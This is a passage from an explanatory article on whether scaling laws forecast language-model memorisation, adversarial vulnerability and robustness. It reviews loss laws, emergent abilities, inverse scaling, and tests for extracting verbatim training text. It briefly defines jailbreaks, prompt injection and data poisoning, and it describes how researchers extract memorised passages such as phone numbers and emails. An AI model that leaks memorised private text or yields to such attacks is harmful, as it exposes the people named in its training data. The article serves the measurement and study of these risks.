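# Do scaling laws predict memorisation, adversarial vulnerability and robustness as well as they predict loss?

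## Scaling laws for loss, and what a comparable law for risk would need

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, that relates some property of a machine-learning model to the model's size, the amount of its training data or the computing power used to train it. The best-known examples concern language models, which predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers fit such a formula to small, cheap models and use it to estimate how well a large, expensive one should predict text. Researchers know much less about whether similar formulas hold for measures of risk, such as how much of its training text a model repeats, how easily an attacker can make it fail, and how well it handles input unlike its training data.

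### The loss law, term by term

Researchers score a language model by running it on real text and recording the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats (dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits). The model's loss is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

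Loss depends on N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D, the number of tokens in training. Together they determine C, the training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to change the parameter, which gives C ≈ 6ND.

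The most widely used law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that remains at any scale because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the added loss from a model too small to represent all the patterns in language, and B/D^b is the added loss from too little training. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Because the terms add, increasing one resource does not reduce the loss caused by a shortage of the other. With D fixed, even an infinitely large model has a loss of E + B/D^b.

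The constants below let anyone compute a prediction by hand. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the law to 240 training runs that they reconstructed from one of Hoffmann's figures, and got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, N^0.3478 is about 5,915, so the size term is 0.0815. D^0.3658 is about 27,737, so the data term is 0.0752. The predicted loss is 1.974 nats. The table repeats the calculation for Gopher, an older DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute, and also with the constants that Hoffmann's team originally obtained.

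| Model and constants | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, refitted | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Gopher, refitted | 1.8172 | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla, original | 1.6934 | 0.0852 | 0.1423 | 1.9209 |
| Gopher, original | 1.6934 | 0.0532 | 0.2206 | 1.9672 |

Both sets of constants predict a lower loss for Chinchilla, the smaller model trained on more data. Their predictions for Chinchilla's loss differ by 0.05 nats, twice the gap between the two models predicted with the refitted constants.

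The size term and the data term are each a power law, a relation of the form y = aN^b. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) defines power-law decay by its constant slope on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold increase in a resource multiplies the excess loss by the same factor. With an exponent of 0.3478, using ten times as many parameters cuts the size term to 45% of its value, and halving that term takes about 7.3 times as many.

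A log-linear law is easy to confuse with a power law over a short range. Under a log-linear law, y rises by a fixed *amount* with each tenfold increase in scale. Suppose some failure rate is 1% at 100 million parameters and 2% at one billion. A power law through those points gives 8% at 100 billion, while a log-linear law gives 4%. Both laws fit the two measurements equally well, and neither can hold indefinitely because a rate cannot exceed 100%.

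### How the loss law changed

Kaplan and colleagues trained models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that, with ample data, loss fell in proportion to parameter count raised to the power −0.076, so each doubling of size cut loss by about 5%. They concluded that developers with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice for a couple of years.

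Kaplan's recommendation for how to divide compute between model size (N) and training data (D) turned out to be wrong, or at least badly off. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that N and D should grow at equal rates, about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They traced part of the disagreement to Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the adjustments during training. Kaplan used the same schedule for long and short runs, which made the short ones look worse than they should have. Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion at a scale beyond the fit by training Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher on nearly every task they measured. They acknowledged having only two comparable runs that large.

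The conclusion held up better than the fitted constants. Hoffmann's team reported an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455 for how the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would need around 600,000 training runs. One of the original researchers confirmed that the fitting software had stopped too early. The refit gave an exponent of 0.51, with an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, and lowered the recommended ratio from roughly 70 tokens per parameter to 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the fit from the published figure and obtains an interval about 0.045 wide, over forty times the width Hoffmann's team reported.

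More recent work changes the formula itself. The 2022 law treats every training token as new, but developers short of good text now train on the same text several times. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) add a penalty for repetition. Its simplest version is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R the number of extra passes and U the number of unique tokens. The penalty grows with model size, N, because repetition harms large models more. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, the 2022 law recommends 700 million parameters and ten passes, while the fullest version of the new law recommends 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and perplexity (e raised to the loss) was 20.4 for the old recommendation and 17.7 for the new.

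Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, also bound the loss from above. In the 2022 formula, loss goes to infinity as the amount of training data approaches zero. Their formula instead levels off at the loss of a model that has learned nothing and guesses uniformly, which is about 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Any law for a failure *rate* will also need both an upper and a lower bound.

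### The quantities in question

Researchers who study memorisation call a training text extractable if the model reproduces it word for word when given the words that preceded it. For example, given the opening line of a village choir's web page from its training data, a model might reproduce the text that follows, including the secretary's phone number. The memorisation rate is the share of tested training sequences that are extractable under a stated test. Duplication, the number of times a text appears in the training data, matters for interpreting this rate. Two related concepts, membership inference and capacity, do not require the model to reproduce text. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Capacity is the most information about its training data, in bits, that a model can store.

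*Adversarial vulnerability.* An adversarial input is one chosen to make a model fail, such as a wording that gets a shop's chatbot to grant a refund without a receipt when it is supposed to refuse. A jailbreak is an adversarial input that gets a safety-trained model to give help it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection places instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to divert it from its user's task. In data poisoning, an attacker plants training examples to change how the finished model behaves.

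The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the model fails as the attacker intended, given a stated budget of queries, attempts or FLOPs. For classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest permitted attack they tried. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them.

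*Robustness to changed inputs.* Distribution shift is a difference between training and test inputs that no adversary has chosen, as when a phone app that can name plants in sharp daytime photographs is given a blurred one taken at dusk. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia instead of the web text they had trained on, loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and improved in step with loss on the web text. This is encouraging, but the shift was mild, and average loss is quite different from whether an app names a plant correctly.

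### Four tests for a proposed law

Loss has had years of scrutiny, and its record suggests what to ask of a law for any of these other quantities.

**Fit** is how closely the curve passes through the points used to draw it. This is the easiest test to pass, since a formula with enough constants can fit nearly any data, but it still catches mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues found that reporting Hoffmann's data exponent as 0.28 rather than 0.2849 inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, enough to make the fit visibly worse.

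A **held-out size** test fits the law on smaller models, then predicts the result for a larger one that was left out. It measures extrapolation, which is what people want scaling laws for. When Bryant and Liu held out the tenth of Hoffmann's runs that used the most compute, the 2022 formula's loss predictions were off by about 2.3% and those of their own formula by 0.8%. On a set of runs with repeated data, the errors were 9.3% and 6%. A law for memorisation or jailbreaks need not be as accurate, but it should at least come with comparable error figures.

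**Transfer.** The exponent in a scaling law for loss often changes with the model family or dataset. Lovelace and colleagues took published constants fitted to Hoffmann's runs and applied them to another group's single-pass runs, where they explained 71% of the variation. Refitted constants explained 99%, so the same formula worked well but needed new constants. The exponent can also depend on how N, the parameter count, is defined. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that Hoffmann's main results hold under three readings of the parameter counts that differ by up to 15%. But adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters for every model moved the size exponent anywhere from 0.20 to 0.48. Including or excluding the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers, can have a similar effect. *From Approximation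 to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model. Outsiders may also find transfer hard to check. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed over 50 scaling-law papers and found that many omit details needed to reproduce them.

A comparable law for risk would need to hold when the same behaviour is scored with a different **metric**. The scaling law for loss is the same in bits as in nats, but performance on practical tasks often does not follow loss as closely. Risk measures are more prone to this problem because they involve so many choices, such as how many attempts an attacker gets. If a model fails on 1% of independent attack attempts, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds in 63% of cases. Halving the rate per attempt reduces the rate per case only to 39%, so a power law in one of these measures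 is not a power law in the other.

### Why four or five model sizes are weak evidence

Many proposed scaling laws for risk are fitted to only a few models, because researchers use whatever sizes a developer has released. Fitting so few models can leave a wide confidence interval on the exponent, which is the range of values that the data cannot reasonably exclude.

For loss, which is the good case, Besiroglu and colleagues used 240 runs to estimate the exponent for model size at 0.348, with a standard error of 0.02. This gives a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.39. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the number of runs, so five runs would give an interval from 0.08 to 0.62. Even this is optimistic, because the formula has five constants, and fitting them to five runs would leave no data to check the fit.

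Risk measurements are also noisier than loss, which is averaged over a great many tokens. An attack success rate may come from 200 prompts, and if the true rate is 5%, chance alone gives that measurement a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, almost a third of the rate itself. Suppose a researcher measures such a rate at five model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 100 million to 10 billion parameters, with scatter of about 25% around a fitted power law of exponent 0.3. The 95% interval on the exponent is 0.10 to 0.50, so the predicted growth in the rate from 10 billion to a trillion parameters ranges from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 10. Without the largest model, the interval widens to −0.08 to 0.68, and the researcher cannot say whether the risk rises with scale.

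Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) take a more relaxed view in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*. They call five models "a safe bet" and say the models can be small. But their advice is about loss, where the scatter is far smaller, and they too find that more models generally improve the prediction.

Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so a trend across a few casually tuned ones may reflect their tuning more than their size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss laws on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations a law appeared, and with 256 it was accurate.

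More runs do not entirely remove the problem either. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) reanalysed four published sets of loss measurements, looking for curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard method returns. When these curves were extended to 300 times the largest training run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Imperfect fitting caused part of the spread, but on synthetic data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold.

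## Why predictable loss does not guarantee predictable behaviour

Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would only predict an average over a large amount of text. Most questions about risk are narrower, such as whether the model will recite a particular page or whether a particular adversarial prompt will succeed. A smooth loss curve can fail to predict these outcomes because the behaviour has a threshold, because it involves only a tiny part of the data, or because someone is searching for the model's worst case.

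### Thresholds, tails and worst cases

To reproduce a 50-token passage exactly, a model must produce 50 correct tokens in a row. If it gives each correct token the same probability p and samples each token from its predicted probabilities, it reproduces the passage with probability p^50.

| Probability of each right token | Loss on the passage (nats per token) | Chance of exact reproduction |
|---|---|---|
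| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 60.5% |

Loss falls by less than a tenth of a nat from the top row to the bottom, while exact reproduction becomes over a hundred times more likely.

Equal probabilities are a simplification, since real passages mix easy tokens with ones that are hard to guess, like the digits of a phone number. This mix doesn't affect the result for a single passage with a given average loss, because the chance of exact reproduction is always e^(−50 × the passage's average loss). But differences in average loss between passages can greatly change the mean reproduction rate. For example, if two passages have losses of 0.010 and 0.201, which average 0.105, the model reproduces the first 60.5% of the time and the second almost never. The mean rate is about 30%, compared with 0.5% if both passages had a loss of 0.105. The rate also depends on how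 the model picks tokens. A model set to always output its most likely token would reproduce the passage every time in all three rows, because a token with a probability above one half is always the most likely.

Memorisation is concentrated in a few sequences that the model predicts far better than the rest. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens make 28 billion passages of 50 tokens. If loss on one in every 10,000 of these passages dropped from 2 nats per token to 0.01, the model would go from practically never reproducing those 2.8 million passages to reproducing each of them 60% of the time. Average loss on the training text would fall by only 0.0002 nats per token, which is too little for anyone to notice. Developers usually measure loss on text they kept out of training, where the change might not show at all, so researchers measure extraction directly.

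Averages are even less informative when there is an attacker. Suppose one model fails on one prompt in a million and a larger model fails on one in ten million. The larger model's average failure rate is ten times lower, but an attacker who can find a failing prompt for each model beats both every time. Security then depends on how hard those prompts are to find, and average loss contains almost no information about that. The difficulty depends on whether failing prompts resemble one another, whether the attacker can inspect the model's parameters, and how many attempts the attacker gets. In some experiments, the attacker's success follows its own power law in the number of attempts.

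### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

By 2022 researchers had collected many tasks on which small models scored close to zero and large ones suddenly did well. They called these emergent abilities, and some worried that dangerous abilities might also appear without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. Their model adds scale to the exact-match calculation. They let loss fall as a power law in the number of parameters, converted it to a probability of getting each token right, and raised that to the power of the answer's length in tokens. The resulting accuracy curve stays near zero and then rises sharply, although the loss falls smoothly. This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. They acknowledged that this is false but found that the curve still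 had the right general shape.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. It tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Accuracy on whole answers jumped with model size, but the same answers improved smoothly when scored by edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens that would have to change to make an answer correct. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers, so the smaller test had made low scores look like zeros. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two metrics, both of which give all-or-nothing credit.

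The choice of metric accounts for many sudden jumps, but later work found some that remain when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored partly trained models on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability of the right answer and another continuous score. Performance still began to improve only once loss had dropped below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models to do addition, varying the random seed. They replaced exact match with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously, and the results still fell into separate clusters. Chance in training determined which cluster a model fell into, so a curve based on model size cannot predict this for a single run. *Understanding AI from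 the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some sudden jumps but not all.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises a practical objection for risk assessment: people often care about the abrupt metric itself, and it is unclear whether anyone can predict it from the smooth one. A leaked phone number with one wrong digit is useless to whoever wanted it, so a metric that gives partial credit would measure the wrong thing. Researchers may also find the right smooth metric only after they have seen the abrupt metric jump.

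### How often task performance follows loss

To forecast a large model's score on a task, developers often fit a "downstream" scaling law, which relates task performance to loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often such laws hold, using results from Gadre and colleagues (2024), who trained models of various sizes on several collections of web text and tested them on 46 tasks. In the best case, performance plotted against a simple transformation of loss, such as its exponential, forms a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) came close to this. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose suddenly along an S-shaped curve.

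The 39% figure counts the shapes of curves from one set of models and does not measure forecast error. A task with an S-shaped curve might still be quite predictable with the right formula and enough large models. Gadre's team found that error averaged over many tasks followed loss closely, so the average can be regular even when most individual tasks are not.

Changing the text used to measure loss can even reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared how well models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, answered questions about a conversation. The RedPajama models reached good performance sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on computer code. This is probably because RedPajama includes code, which lowers loss on code without helping as much with conversation.

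The same task can also scale differently in two laboratories. On a test of common-sense questions, performance changed direction in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean scaling law in another group's, which used a different number of answer choices. The second group's models showed no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions, but their losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from flaws in the experiments, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might remove it.

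*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from much the same group, examined how much information is lost by averaging. The researchers trained a small neural network to forecast a language model's accuracy on 66 tasks from the first fifth of the model's training run. The network used the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens, and its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. An S-shaped curve fitted to average loss was off by 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. In another comparison, adding the average token probability to a network that otherwise used only past accuracies made its forecasts worse on eight of ten benchmarks, whereas adding the individual probabilities helped.

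### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Inverse scaling is a fall in performance as models grow. The best-known examples come from a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Inverse Scaling*. Entrants submitted tasks, and the organisers ran them on OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. They awarded prizes to 11 of 99 entries.

Several winning tasks are relevant to memorisation and security. In Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a phrase that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently, and larger models are more likely to supply the famous ending. In another task, models must copy a sentence without correcting its spelling mistake, and larger models correct it more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. The researchers also found other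 causes, such as an easier task within the real one that models may do instead. On the prompt-injection task, models first got better with scale and then worse, so tests on small models would have wrongly suggested continued improvement.

Many of the declines reversed at larger scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Performance kept falling on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and rose throughout on one. Extending the contest's downward curves would therefore have predicted the wrong direction on seven of the 11 tasks. The recovery was often incomplete, leaving the largest model's score close to or below the smallest model's. Adding one worked example to the prompt ended the steady decline on the four tasks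 where performance had kept falling, so the trend depended on the prompt as well as on model size.

Contest entrants were looking for failures, so their success rate is weak evidence of how common inverse scaling is. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for it in ordinary benchmarks, using 19 recent models that answer questions about images. They compared a smaller and a larger model from the same family on each category of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons (3.6%), the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. Many of these differences may be due to chance, since only 133 pass a conventional significance test, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. But a few are large and recur across families. On a puzzle about fitting image pieces together, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, 22 points above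 the 32-billion-parameter model in its family, and a Molmo model with 4 billion parameters scored about 21 points above one with 8 billion. The benchmarks' overall scores mostly rose with model size, which hid these reversals.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports similar cases in text across four model families. On the problems where larger models do worse, small models average 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. Selecting problems for this pattern guarantees some gap, so the figures are better evidence that such problems exist than of how much they matter overall.

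### When forecasts work

Some researchers think the pessimism about downstream laws has gone too far. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss and fitted task accuracy, Q, directly to training compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. They offer no mechanism for the formula, but the exact-match example suggests one reason it might work. The negative logarithm of the chance of reproducing 50 tokens is 50 times the loss, so taking the logarithm removes the threshold.

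Krajewski and colleagues tested this law by fitting it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, then predicting the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute on 12 benchmarks. The average error was 2 percentage points, with errors ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics. In a separate comparison, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average. Methods that first forecast the model's loss on the right answers and then converted it to accuracy were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

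The basic law assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and a fixed mixture of training data, which are fairly strict conditions. Models trained on C4 alone stayed near chance on code and mathematics. The fit also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a developer may need to forecast a memorisation rate or attack success rate of 1%.

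Holding the training data fixed seems to matter most. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models from 14 to 600 million parameters fall on a single curve relating performance to loss for every task, and performance always improves as loss falls, whether the models trained on repeated text or on paraphrases of it. In their 2026 work on small models, Lourie and colleagues likewise assume that models trained on the same data have equal capabilities if their loss is equal. This is compatible with the 2025 findings, many of which involve different data or tests. However, a single curve may still have a steep stretch, and experiments on small models will miss it if it lies beyond their range.

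A better-chosen metric improves prediction when the data do differ. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. Loss on generic web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the models' performance, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. They also ran each model over solutions written by stronger models and recorded statistics such as how highly it ranked each next token. A combination of these statistics, tuned on other tasks, had a correlation of 0.81. An equivalent for risk would be to record the probability a model gives to a private passage or a harmful answer before it produces one in full.

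Even the right metric on the right data cannot account for what developers do to a model after pretraining, the initial training on text prediction. Most safety training happens then, so a model's resistance to jailbreaks can change while its pretraining loss stays the same. This has become a policy issue. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that AI developers should adopt loss as a common measure of progress and use it to inform safety standards. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability, as The Rupture Brief (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*.

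Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' unpublished models.

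## How the amount of extractable training text grows with scale

Loss poorly predicts whether a model can reproduce a given passage, so researchers test for this directly. Larger models nearly always reproduce more training text, but how much more depends on which passages researchers test, how often those passages appeared in training and what counts as a match.

### The extraction test

A researcher takes a sequence from the training data, usually 100 tokens long, and prompts the model with the first 50 tokens, called the prefix. The model then generates 50 more. If these all match the 50 tokens that came next in the training data, the sequence is extractable. Fifty tokens is about 25 words, longer than a typical English sentence, so an exact match rarely happens by luck.

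Researchers measure memorisation on samples of the training set because testing all of it would take too much computing time. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), who also used samples, estimated in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that a single graphics processor would need over 30 years to run one 6-billion-parameter model through its 800 gigabytes of training text.

In the usual test, greedy extraction, the model outputs its most likely token at every step, so each prefix gives one fixed continuation, which either matches the training text or doesn't. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed that this test can miss text the model is able to reproduce. On one passage, Pythia 12B (an open model with 12 billion parameters) ranked the correct token first for 36 tokens in a row, then ranked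 the next one second. Greedy generation therefore chose a wrong token and never returned to the passage. But when the model samples its tokens, as most chatbots do, it produces the exact passage 16.2% of the time.

Probabilistic extraction calculates the chance that a model will output the 50 correct tokens by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each one. A single pass of the model over the true text provides all 50 probabilities without generating any text. With a 16.2% chance per attempt, 13 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success.

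The apparent effect of scale depends on which of the two tests is used. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia models on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was in the models' training data.

| Model | Greedy rate | Highest rate with repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.76% | not given |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.3% | 9.04% |
| Pythia 12B | 3.07% | 16.07% |

Hayes and colleagues conclude that greedy extraction underestimates the risk more for larger models. Between the two larger models, this is true in percentage points, as the gap between the sampling and greedy rates widens from 7.7 to 13. But the ratio of the sampling rate to the greedy rate falls from 7.0 to 5.2, because the greedy rate grew 2.4-fold and the sampling rate only 1.8-fold. The two tests can also rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar open model, but a lower rate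 under repeated sampling.

Exact matching also counts one misplaced comma as a failure, so its figures are best read as minimums. Near-verbatim tests accept continuations within a few token edits of the original. A 50-token passage has over a trillion variants with at most two substitutions, too many to check. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore search for the most likely variants and add up their probabilities, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the chance of near-verbatim extraction. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model had a 14.3% chance of an exact match, and adding two near matches raised this to 35.8%. On Wikipedia text, the share of sequences that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when near matches were included.

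### Telling memorisation from good guessing

Some of the growth in extraction might come from better guessing rather than more memorisation, because larger models predict all text better. For example, a model can continue "11, 12, 13" without having seen that sequence in training.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models complete more of their training text simply because they guess better. They gave the same prompts to the GPT-Neo family, which trained on an 825-gigabyte public collection called the Pile, and to OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which did not. GPT-Neo 1.3B completed 40% of the test sequences exactly, and a GPT-2 model of similar size completed about 6%. Most of what GPT-2 completed was uninteresting text such as number sequences and stock phrases. The GPT-2 models' scores also hardly grew with size, which is stronger evidence than the 6% itself that better guessing doesn't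 explain the trend.

The other control tests the same model on different text. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 2.8B emails from a collection outside its training data. They counted an email as extracted if the model had at least a 10% chance of producing its continuation within a given number of attempts. The extraction rate for these unseen emails was practically zero up to 50,000 attempts. Even with a very large number of attempts, it stayed below 1%, while the rate for training emails was over 5%.

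Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used both controls. They count a passage as extracted if the model would produce it at least once in 1,000 attempts. When they tested Llama models on four books published after training had ended, only copyright notices and popular quotations reached that threshold. In one book, the most likely of the other passages fell short by 13 orders of magnitude. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that did not train on whole copyrighted books, could complete only famous quotations from one book, including a passage of the King James Bible. It had presumably seen those quotations elsewhere.

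### Nineteen points for every tenfold increase

Carlini and colleagues produced the best-known scaling law for extraction. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the share of extractable sequences rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. This log-linear fit explained 99.8% of the variation.

The 19 points come from a sample in which heavily repeated text is overrepresented compared with the Pile as a whole. Most text in the Pile appears once or a few times, so a random sample of 50,000 sequences would contain almost nothing that appears hundreds of times. To study the effect of repetition, the researchers instead drew 1,000 sequences from each of many bands, such as those that occur 6 to 8 times and those that occur 724 to 861 times. This raises the measured rates because heavily repeated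 text is much easier to extract.

They also drew a uniform sample, in which model size had a far smaller effect. With prompts of 950 tokens, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7% of sequences and the smallest model 4%. That is under 2 percentage points per tenfold increase in model size, about a tenth of the headline figure. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL completed 2%. From these results, they estimated that the largest model could reproduce at least 1% of the Pile that GPT-2 XL could not.

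Longer prompts also extract more memorised text. On the weighted sample, the largest model completed 33% of sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. An outsider with only a sentence of a private document will therefore extract less than an auditor who has the training data. The effect of prompt length also makes two memorisation rates comparable only if the prompts were equally long.

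Carlini and colleagues did not hold out a model to test how well their log-linear fit extrapolates, but data in their appendix allow a rough check. On one test set, their four models memorised 4,812, 10,391, 12,148 and 14,792 sequences, from smallest to largest. A log-linear fit to the three smaller models predicts 14,048 for the largest, which is 5% too low. A power law fitted to the same three predicts about 16,000, which is 8% too high. The log-linear fit does slightly better, but this is an easy test because the largest model is only 2.2 times the size of the next one down.

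The law transfers badly to other model families. Carlini and colleagues repeated the work on OPT, Meta's family of models, whose training data overlaps with the Pile and had most duplicates removed. Extraction again rose with size, but the effect was orders of magnitude smaller. Even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised less of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model. Google's T5 models learn to fill in blanks, and a 3-billion-parameter version perfectly restored 3.5% of sequences that occur 100 times in its training data. GPT-Neo 2.7B completed 53.6% of the sequences repeated that often in its own training data, though the tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. Applying the 19-point rule to either family would have given badly wrong predictions.

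### Why the straight line has to bend

A line that passes through 40% at 1.3 billion parameters and rises 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters would reach 0% at about 10 million parameters and 100% at about 1.9 trillion. An extraction rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the curve must flatten at both ends.

One can think of each passage as having a threshold, the model size at which it becomes extractable. The extraction rate at a given model size is the share of passages with thresholds below that size. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the rate rises linearly with the logarithm of model size until every passage is extractable. The weighted sample may have helped produce such a spread, because its repetition bands are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and repetition lowers the threshold. If so, the near-perfect fit partly reflects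 the choice of text.

The Enron results in the table above are consistent with this. Fitted to the greedy rates of the two smaller Pythia models, a log-linear law predicts 2.1% for the largest and a power law predicts 2.8%. The measured rate was 3.07%. An S-shaped curve would accelerate while rates are low, as they are on the emails, and be nearly straight in the middle, as on the weighted sample. Three models are too few to establish that, but they do show that someone who measures a rate of 1% on small models should not assume it will grow by a fixed number of points.

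Extraction also grows with the number of times a text is repeated in training, and the shape of that growth depends on the training objective. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters on about 103 billion tokens, including book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. With ordinary left-to-right training, extraction grew with the logarithm of the number of repetitions and then began to level off. They trained a matching model to fill gaps using the text on both sides, a common method for coding assistants. Its extraction rate started lower but grew roughly in proportion to the number of repetitions, overtaking the ordinary model at 128. The two models performed almost identically on standard benchmarks, so neither size nor general ability explains the difference.

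### Hubble: planting text at random

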